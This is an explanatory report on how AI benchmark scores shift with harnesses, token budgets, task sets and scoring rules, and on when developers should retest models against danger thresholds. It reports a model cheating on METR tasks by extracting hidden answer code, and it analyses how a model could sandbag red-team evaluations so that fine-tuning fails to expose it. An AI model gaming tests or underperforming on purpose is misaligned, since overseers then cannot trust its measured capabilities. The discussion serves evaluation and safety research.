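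AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. This is sensible for tracking a trend, but it makes the result a poor upper bound on what a model can do. Models with the same limit can also use different numbers of tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing electronic circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

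In its March experiment, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Suppose Alder solves 20% of its tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 4 points with every doubling. It would reach 40% after five doublings, at 80 million tokens. This would not be expensive for a serious attacker, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

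The straight line may overstate how quickly Alder's score will rise. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that after their fastest stage each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain. If Alder slowed down in the same way, it would need more than 80 million tokens to reach 40%, or might never get there. The developer can check by running the test at 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens, where a steady gain of 4 points per doubling would produce scores of 24%, 28%, 32% and 36%.

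## Published scores that changed while the model stayed the same

Published scores also change outside experiments, when a benchmark's owner adds a harness, replaces some tasks or corrects a calculation. Records of these changes cover newer models than most of the experiments described so far, but they are weaker evidence about causes because several things often change at once. They show how far scores moved in particular cases. Large changes attract more attention than small ones, so these may be much larger than typical changes.

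### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so wasted moves lower the score. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

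In the Standard harness, the model keeps notes and chooses which of them to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the highest level and the 99.9% from two levels below it. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at all six levels, which allows a fairer comparison:

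| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At equal effort, the adapter harness scored 36 to 81 points higher than the Standard one. Oddly, the Standard harness scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning, which is a reason not to read much into any single row. But the worst adapter score is 34 points above the best Standard score. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, and where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall, so a larger token budget can't explain the gap.

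#### What the Standard harness left out

The likely mechanism was already public. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

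OpenAI changed the harness to keep Sol's earlier reasoning and use compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the official harness differed from the conditions Sol was trained in.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. ARC Prize later tested Astra and also found a large effect from the same two features, which makes OpenAI's account more believable. Neither organisation reported a score with only one of the features switched on, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If private reasoning was turned off in Astra's runs without reasoning, there was little of it to preserve, and most of the 61.5-point difference must come from compaction or something else in the harness.

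#### Which comparisons the two scores permit

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Epoch AI also recommends treating ranking models and measuring their best performance as separate tasks. Astra scored higher than 62.7% the same day, so that figure was not its limit.

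Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology site, corrected its earlier coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which points out that Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness as Sol. That reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55.

Comparing both models on the other harness would also be fair. If OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's official score in the same proportion as its score on the public games, Sol would reach about 22%. Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort, so it would lead by about 76 points. Astra is far ahead on either harness, but the size of the improvement depends on which one both models use.

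Using the same interface for every model also affects some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when the harness discards it. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. Some of the spread in the Standard ranking may therefore reflect how well each model performs without a memory. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage under these conditions. That is reasonable to test, but customers choosing between products will rarely have to use them that way.

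The magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures, according to TNW. Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Without a record of which of these changed, readers can't tell whether a new score corrects an error or comes from a different configuration.

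### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon works like AISI's 80% one, but with a success rate of one half. METR has the model attempt a set of tasks of different lengths, then fits a curve that predicts its success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the predicted success rate is one half. A published horizon depends on the choice of tasks, the estimates of how long people take, the rule for counting a success and the method of fitting the curve. METR has revised all of these while the models stayed the same.

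#### New tasks

In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The following month, METR (2026) raised the estimate to 320 minutes. It had expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and had edited 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours had risen from 14 to 31. METR had also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

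METR also ran the old tasks in the new software for five models, so the effects of the new software and the new tasks can be told apart. Results for three of the models appear below, as time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

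For Opus 4.5, the new software accounts for a 19-minute fall in the horizon and the new tasks for a 50-minute rise. Chance could explain both, since the 95% interval for the middle figure runs from 106 to 1,258 minutes. Even so, a fall under the new software does not support the idea that better elicitation raised the horizon. Two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better on the old tasks in the old software. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the software, although o3 did about equally well on the new tasks in the old and new software.

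The new suite also changed the apparent speed of progress. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new trends measure slightly different things.

#### A new calculation

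In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old calculation included a penalty on *β*, which made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, without any new attempts at the tasks.

A shallow curve inflates a strong model's horizon because the suite has few tasks long enough for the model to fail, so the curve has to be extended from shorter ones. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and those are the longest tasks in the suite. From the same results, the curve reaches 50% at four hours with *β* = 1 and at about 5.7 hours with *β* = 0.8.

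Because of this sensitivity, passing more tasks can lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction, despite failing some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed all of those short tasks, the result was only 9 hours, because the curve could now fall more steeply. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, as one would expect with fewer failures.

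The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR suspects that it mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the scale. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible.

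All these values lie within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. One of the original work's main authors wrote in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

#### Counting attempts that cheat

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the widest range. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard agent harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same attempts:

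| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The usual rule treats Sol as unable to do a task that it might have completed honestly. Counting the cheating as success credits Sol with skills it may not have used. Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated removes all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks matter most for a horizon this high. As with leaked answers, the best remedy would be to close the loophole and run the task again.

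The harness may have influenced this result too. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Stating the rules more firmly in the prompts might therefore change the score under any of the three treatments.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Since the horizon couldn't support that conclusion, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

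#### Which changes say something about elicitation

Of the changes so far, only the ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence of an elicitation gap:

| Published change | What differed | Did the model make new attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, 62.7% and 98.6% at equal effort | the harness | yes |
| Opus 4.5, 289 to 320 minutes | mostly the tasks, partly the testing software | yes |
| Recent models, down by up to 20% | the curve-fitting method | no |
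| Opus 4.6, 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | which tasks counted | no |
| Sol, 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | the treatment of cheating | no |

If a score changes but the attempts stay the same, the change isn't evidence that anyone got better performance out of the model. It can still make an earlier claim unsafe to rely on. If a developer had promised to act when a model's horizon passed 100 hours, it would have had to decide whether Sol had passed that threshold, which would have depended on how cheating was counted.

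METR's chart also compares some models that ran in different harnesses. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks and then picks a suitable harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. Part of the difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how well the chosen harness suited each one.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

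ARC Prize compared two harnesses on one benchmark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists the accuracy and cost of each run on several benchmarks. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL data on 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Most HAL benchmarks have a general harness, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and a specialist harness built for that benchmark.

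In the strongest cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI normally cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress. The size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline. They say that a baseline without tools would have made many of the harnesses look much better, and that specialist harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere.

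Most specialist harnesses raised average accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a harness that has the model debug its own work made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used, switching to a specialist harness helped some models and hurt others.

#### Rankings

Uneven effects like those on GAIA can change a ranking. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well the order of the models in one harness predicts their order in another, using a statistic called Kendall's *τ*. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their relative order is

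(1 + *τ*) / 2

On GAIA, *τ* was 0.17, so a pair of models kept its order about 58% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order largely held. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the benchmark's own harness to Claude Code partly reversed the order. That comparison appears to include only Claude models, so it is weak evidence of how other companies' models would rank.

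The paper is inconsistent about how common reordering is. Its main text says most benchmarks show substantial reordering, while its appendix says most pairs of harnesses preserve the ranking moderately well. Both descriptions could fit the same moderate correlations. The safer conclusion is that a new harness can reorder a leaderboard, as GAIA shows, not that it usually will.

#### Do harnesses matter more than models?

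Gundlach and colleagues also claim that, at a given price, harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the run's cost, which accounted for about 52% of the variation after adjusting for the number of terms. Then they added either a term for each model or a term for each harness, and the harness terms improved the prediction more.

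The comparison favours harnesses because most of them appear on only one benchmark, so their terms can take whatever values fit that benchmark best. A model's term has to be the same on every benchmark, even if the model is good at browsing and bad at science.

Suppose model P scores 20 points higher than model Q on a browsing benchmark and 20 points lower on a science benchmark, whatever the harness. Each benchmark also has a specialist harness that adds 10 points to both models' scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, P and Q are equal, so the model terms explain nothing, while the harness terms explain the 10 points. The analysis would show an effect only for the harness, although choosing the better model for either benchmark adds 20 points, twice as much as choosing the better harness.

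Real models are less extreme, since a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. But the method has a second bias in the same direction, because better models often cost more to run and the calculation attributes that part of their advantage to price before it estimates the effect of the model. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants the most performance per dollar, but it doesn't support the broader claim that a harness adds more to capability than a model does.

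Gundlach and colleagues got similar results whether they added the models or the harnesses first. This shows that the two sets of terms overlap little, but it doesn't fix either problem. A better test would run every model in every harness on several benchmarks and let each model's strength vary by benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* came closer to this on a single benchmark and found that the harness mattered very little overall, but its figure isn't directly comparable because it concerns success on individual tasks, which differ enormously in difficulty.

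### Academic papers about "AI"

Readers can also apply a score to an entirely different model when a paper tests one model in one configuration and presents the result as a finding about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often academic papers do this and how far the models they tested lagged behind the best available.

They searched a large research index for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records that matched, 18,574 evaluated a language model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the abstracts and, where available, the full text, and two people checked a sample of its classifications.

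Gringras and Salahshoor rated the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

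The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text say when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and their main estimate of the median gap is 10.45 points. Assuming a delay of a year lowers it to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than average, so their smaller gap doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. Still, that estimate is much less secure than the finding that papers usually test models behind the leaders.

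Part of the gap also comes from papers that name the model they tested only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as tests of GPT-3.5, the oldest plausible version. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to about 9 points.

The results on configurations don't depend on these guesses. Among the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether that mode was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions as applying to AI in general, and this became more common over time.

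The conclusion "AI cannot diagnose this disease", when based on a test of an old model without tools, implies an upper bound on the performance of systems that were not tested. Readers who want to repeat the test on a newer system may also be unable to find out which configuration produced the result.

*Frontier Lag* doesn't show how many of these conclusions are false, since Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models. They illustrate the possible effect with a series of nine downgrades, such as removing tools or using a smaller model, over which the SWE-Bench Verified score falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the steps were measured directly, and each of those also changes the model version. The others are estimates, so the 9.9% isn't a measured result.

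They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the leaders than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. There would probably be a difference if outdated models were the main reason for negative findings, although results also depend on how hard the task is. Someone has to rerun a particular test to find out whether its negative result still holds.

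## Deciding when to test again

A developer that updates its product every week can't repeat every evaluation for each update. It can require a wide safety margin at the first test, accepting the result only if the score is so far below the danger line that later improvements are unlikely to reach it. Or it can accept a smaller margin and commit to testing again after certain changes.

Retesting works best for changes the developer controls. Alder's developer decides when to add a code tool, so it can rerun the hacking tasks before customers get the tool. It gets no warning when an outsider writes a better harness, as the Naptime project did for GPT-4 Turbo. If the weights are public, a new test may reveal that Alder has become dangerous, but the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely almost entirely on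 the margin.

### How large a margin

Alder solved 20% of its tasks, and the upper end of its confidence interval was about 26%. A threshold of 40% would leave about 14 points for later improvements. Suppose again that each doubling of the token budget adds 4 points. Three and a half doublings, from 2.5 million tokens to about 28 million, would then use up the 14 points. AISI already allows more tokens than that in some of its hacking tests. Any gain from a new code tool would also count against the 14 points.

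Nobody can reliably predict how many points a developer should set aside. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's 2023 rules for managing catastrophic risks, mentioned a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. If the sixfold increase refers to training compute, a single technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues could have used up most or all of the buffer.

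Anthropic later described the margin in words. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording let the company adjust the margin as evidence improved, but an outsider couldn't use it to check whether 14 points would be enough.

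### Testers who stand in for attackers

The developer can set a smaller margin if its own testers have already tried everything that an attacker would try. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, explains when this reasoning works. It has four steps:

1. The developer decides which attackers it is worried about.
2. It assembles a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers' part, that is at least as capable as they are.
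3. The red team tries to get the most dangerous performance it can out of the model.
4. If the red team fails, the developer concludes that the weaker attackers would fail too.

Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The developer then only has to compare two groups of people, which is much easier than working out what anyone could ever do with the model.

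By the same argument, OpenAI's team in the gpt-oss study could represent attackers with a few million dollars and expertise similar to its own, but not a government with far more money and expertise.

Redwood Research accepts that 100 contractors are no match for everyone who experiments with AI models in public, but points out that the contractors can keep up with a lone terrorist because they can read the same published methods. That is true only while they are still working, since a red team that finished in March did not try a method published in June.

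The amount of work matters as well as the skill. 100 contractors who each spend ten days on a model put in 1,000 working days. A lone attacker would need about four years to match that, but 1,000 hobbyists sharing what they find online would need one day. A red team is therefore a better stand-in for small, secretive groups than for a large public community.

Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine learning community over a model's lifetime. It suggests forecasting improvements, or treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation for each. The second approach requires secure weights, because the developer must be able to restrict the model if a later test goes badly.

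#### Models that underperform deliberately

The red team's result also depends on the model trying to succeed. A model that sandbags might fail the red team's tasks and then succeed at similar ones after release. Redwood Research considers two ways to prevent this. The developer can test a version of the model trained to help with every request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself.

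Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. One test task requires the model to collude with another AI, and the model sandbags only on that task. Training never penalises the sandbagging, so the model's failure on the test is weak evidence that it can't collude. With more tasks, a random split would probably put some collusion tasks in the training set, but dangerous tasks are hard to write and most developers have few.

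The training score also has to be lower when the model underperforms. If human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the best the model could give, training won't teach the model to give the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid trying the strategies that would earn a high score, so that training never reinforces them. Redwood Research suggests people could propose a strategy to the model and check that it follows their instructions.

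Sandbagging also has drawbacks for the model. If it deliberately fails only a few tasks, those failures may look odd beside its other results, but if it fails many, ordinary training has more chances to remove the behaviour. Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. A developer can't assume this is still true of a newer model without checking, even if the newer model gets the same score.

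OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers what to do if a model sandbags. OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored, which amounts to a larger safety margin.

### Elicitation that someone else can repeat

Evaluators can compare a new result with an old one only if they know how the earlier team elicited the model's performance. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. AISI wrote a checklist to make its own experiments easier to reproduce and compare.

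Before the main experiment, researchers choose a baseline, decide how to analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They check that answers to the test tasks have not leaked into the material they use to improve the model. They also fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, since nobody can fully specify how to write a good prompt.

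AISI also has its researchers report methods that did not work, which saves the next team from repeating them and helps support an upper-bound claim. "Alder scored 28% after we tried 12 methods" is a much stronger statement than "Alder scored 28%", especially if the 12 include those an attacker would be likely to use.

Evaluators have to decide which failures to fix. Some have nothing to do with the model's skill, such as those caused by a harness that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that light fine-tuning would remove. Evaluators can fix these and rerun the task. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult concept, may reflect a real limit of the model. Evaluators can try to overcome these on practice tasks, but should count any that occur in the final test. Otherwise the harness gradually accumulates hints for the test tasks, and the score no longer predicts performance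 on new ones.

Evaluators who want to measure how much a new configuration changed the score should repeat the old elicitation exactly. If they want to know whether the model is still below the danger threshold, they should use the best methods available now, including any developed since the first test. If they can run only one test, the second is the better choice for a dangerous capability.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

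OpenAI's rules depend mainly on events. The Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies when a significant change in how an existing model is made available means that an earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". A web browser or a code tool could be a significant new feature. So could a much longer context window, although OpenAI doesn't name it.

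The rule for models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself is looser. If the original model was below the "High" risk level, the fine-tuned one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Some exception is sensible, because training a model to reply politely to customers rarely justifies a full evaluation, but OpenAI can't discover an unexpected increase without testing for it. It could close this gap by running its automated evaluations on every fine-tuned version and reserving the expensive tests for those that score unusually well.

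Anthropic's rules depend more on the calendar. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which includes evaluation results and covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

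| Change | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company fine-tunes a model | Covers it if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Separate analysis if the released model is significantly more capable |
| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune | Named as an example | Not named |
| New tools | Covers them if they are significant new features | Not named |
| Longer context | Not named, but could be a significant new feature | Not named |
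| Time passes | Reassessment "as needed" | Risk Report every three to six months |

A fixed schedule covers changes that nobody thought were important, but sometimes late. Anthropic's Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. If Anthropic added a powerful tool just after the first report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered it. An event-based rule can work faster, but only if someone at the company recognises the event as significant.

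Two careful tests a year may well give a better upper bound on a model's capabilities than four rushed ones. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and the company once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In a review at the time, it also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.

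#### Writing down when a result expires

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Under this framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

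Any evaluator could do the same. Alder's developer might write that its result applies to the original weights without a code tool, on runs of up to 5 million tokens, while the weights remain private. An engineer who wants to add a code tool would then know that the safety case needs a new test, without having to judge whether the tool is a significant feature. The list can't include methods nobody has invented, so the developer would still need a margin or a regular review.

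#### A trigger that measures only part of the system

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek site InfoCom, OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well the model itself predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

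Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at building harnesses, but this independence from the harness also limits its use as a trigger for testing again. If a developer gives the same weights a search tool or 20 times the token budget, the perplexity stays the same while the system may become much more capable. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and says it is hard to compare between companies. The other evaluations would therefore have to detect nearly all the changes to the harness and the budget.

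### How much tools contribute to a risk level

Some danger thresholds explicitly mention tools. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A test without tools can't show that a model is below this level, because the definition covers the model with tools.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. After further evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

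That phrase doesn't mean that the tools caused the classification, since the new weights probably made most of the difference. OpenAI's policy is to test models with the best scaffolds available, so its earlier models presumably had tools too, and none of them reached the Critical level. To measure how much the tools contributed, OpenAI would have to run Astra with and without them. It could also run GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra's tools to check whether the tools had improved along with the model.

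OpenAI's safeguards also take tools into account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that the company requires when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. This is a reasonable way to direct expensive monitoring to the most dangerous configurations, but it works only if OpenAI controls which tools the model can use. Someone with a copy of the weights could attach any tools.

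Astra's case also shows how a company can act before it has a firm answer. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that does this may restrict a model that is below the threshold. A repeat test can reduce that risk if it is large enough to show whether the model is over the threshold.

### A repeat test with numbers

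Suppose a third invented model, Cedar, solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer has set the danger line at 45%. The developer adds a code tool and runs the same tasks again. Cedar now solves 14 tasks it failed before but fails 6 it had solved, which raises its score to 38%.

The developer can ask whether the tool made a difference and whether Cedar is still below the line, which need different calculations. For the first question, the developer can use the earlier formula for two harnesses that attempt the same tasks. The change is 8 points, with a standard error of √(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)²/100) / 100, or 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 16.6. Using the same tasks twice makes this interval narrower. With the same scores on two separate sets of 100 tasks, the interval would have run from about −5 to 21.

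For the danger line, the developer needs the 95% interval around the new score, *p*, on *n* tasks:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.38 and *n* = 100, this runs from about 28% to 48%.

The first interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that the old result still holds. The data are compatible with no improvement from the tool, but also with one large enough to take Cedar over the threshold. Since the second interval includes 45%, the test has not ruled out that Cedar is too dangerous. If the developer followed OpenAI's cautious practice, it would apply the stronger safeguards for now.

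It could then run a larger test. The table shows what would happen if the proportions stayed the same on 400 tasks.

| | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks gained and lost | 14 and 6 | 56 and 24 |
| Change in score | 8 points (−0.6 to 16.6) | 8 points (3.7 to 12.3) |
| New score | 38% (28% to 48%) | 38% (33% to 43%) |
| Does the interval exclude 45%? | no | yes |

The larger test shows that the tool helped and that Cedar with this tool is still below the threshold. It did not cover Cedar with a bigger token budget or new weights. The upper end of the interval is only 2 points below the threshold, so even a small further improvement would make another test necessary.

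#### How many tasks are enough

If *d* is the distance between the expected score and the danger line, the interval will just exclude the line when

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*d*)²

For an expected score of 38% and a distance of 7 points, this gives about 185 tasks. But with only 185 tasks, a developer would have roughly an even chance of an inconclusive result, because the observed score could easily be a little above 38%. With 400 tasks, the chance of excluding the line would be about 80%.

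These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and resemble the hacking that the developer is worried about. If the 400 tasks are really 40 tasks with ten minor variants each, the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives. Running each of the original 100 tasks four times would not be enough either, because it would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts but the result would still depend on those 100 tasks. The extra attempts may cost little, since AISI's long hacking runs averaged about $10 each, but writing 300 good new tasks is likely to be expensive.

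The developer also has to report every repeat test. Suppose Cedar's true success rate is exactly 45%. Each test has about a 2.5% chance of giving an interval that lies wholly below the line. A developer who ran ten independent tests and published only the most favourable would have about a 22% chance of publishing such a result.

### Choosing the smallest adequate test

One test can sometimes cover several changes. To check an upper-bound claim, the developer can start with the strongest configuration it expects anyone to use, such as one with a code tool, web search and a large token budget. If Cedar scores above 45% in that configuration, the claim is false and the developer doesn't need to test weaker combinations. Otherwise, the developer should still try a few simpler combinations, because extra tools sometimes make an agent worse.

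A new harness doesn't disprove a claim that a model can perform at least at a certain level, but a customer who has to use the new harness should rerun the tasks that matter to them. A ranking of two models requires testing both with the same change.

The table gives the smallest test likely to be adequate for each change. Every record should also include the exact model version, the date, the number of attempts and the result of each task.

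| Type of change | Claim at risk | Smallest adequate repeat test | Details to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for an unrelated job | "It can still do at least this much", and claims about refusals | Run the old and new weights on the same tasks, count gains and losses, and read a sample of the answers | Training data, method, settings and random seed |
| Fine-tuning on the tested skill, or releasing the weights | "It cannot do more than this" | Fine-tune with the best data and methods available, then test on new tasks with several attempts each | Training compute, methods that failed, and checks for leaked test tasks |
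| A code tool or a new harness | The upper bound and the ranking | Run the same tasks in both harnesses, with both models if the claim is a ranking | Tools, instructions, time limits, faulty runs and how often the model used the tool |
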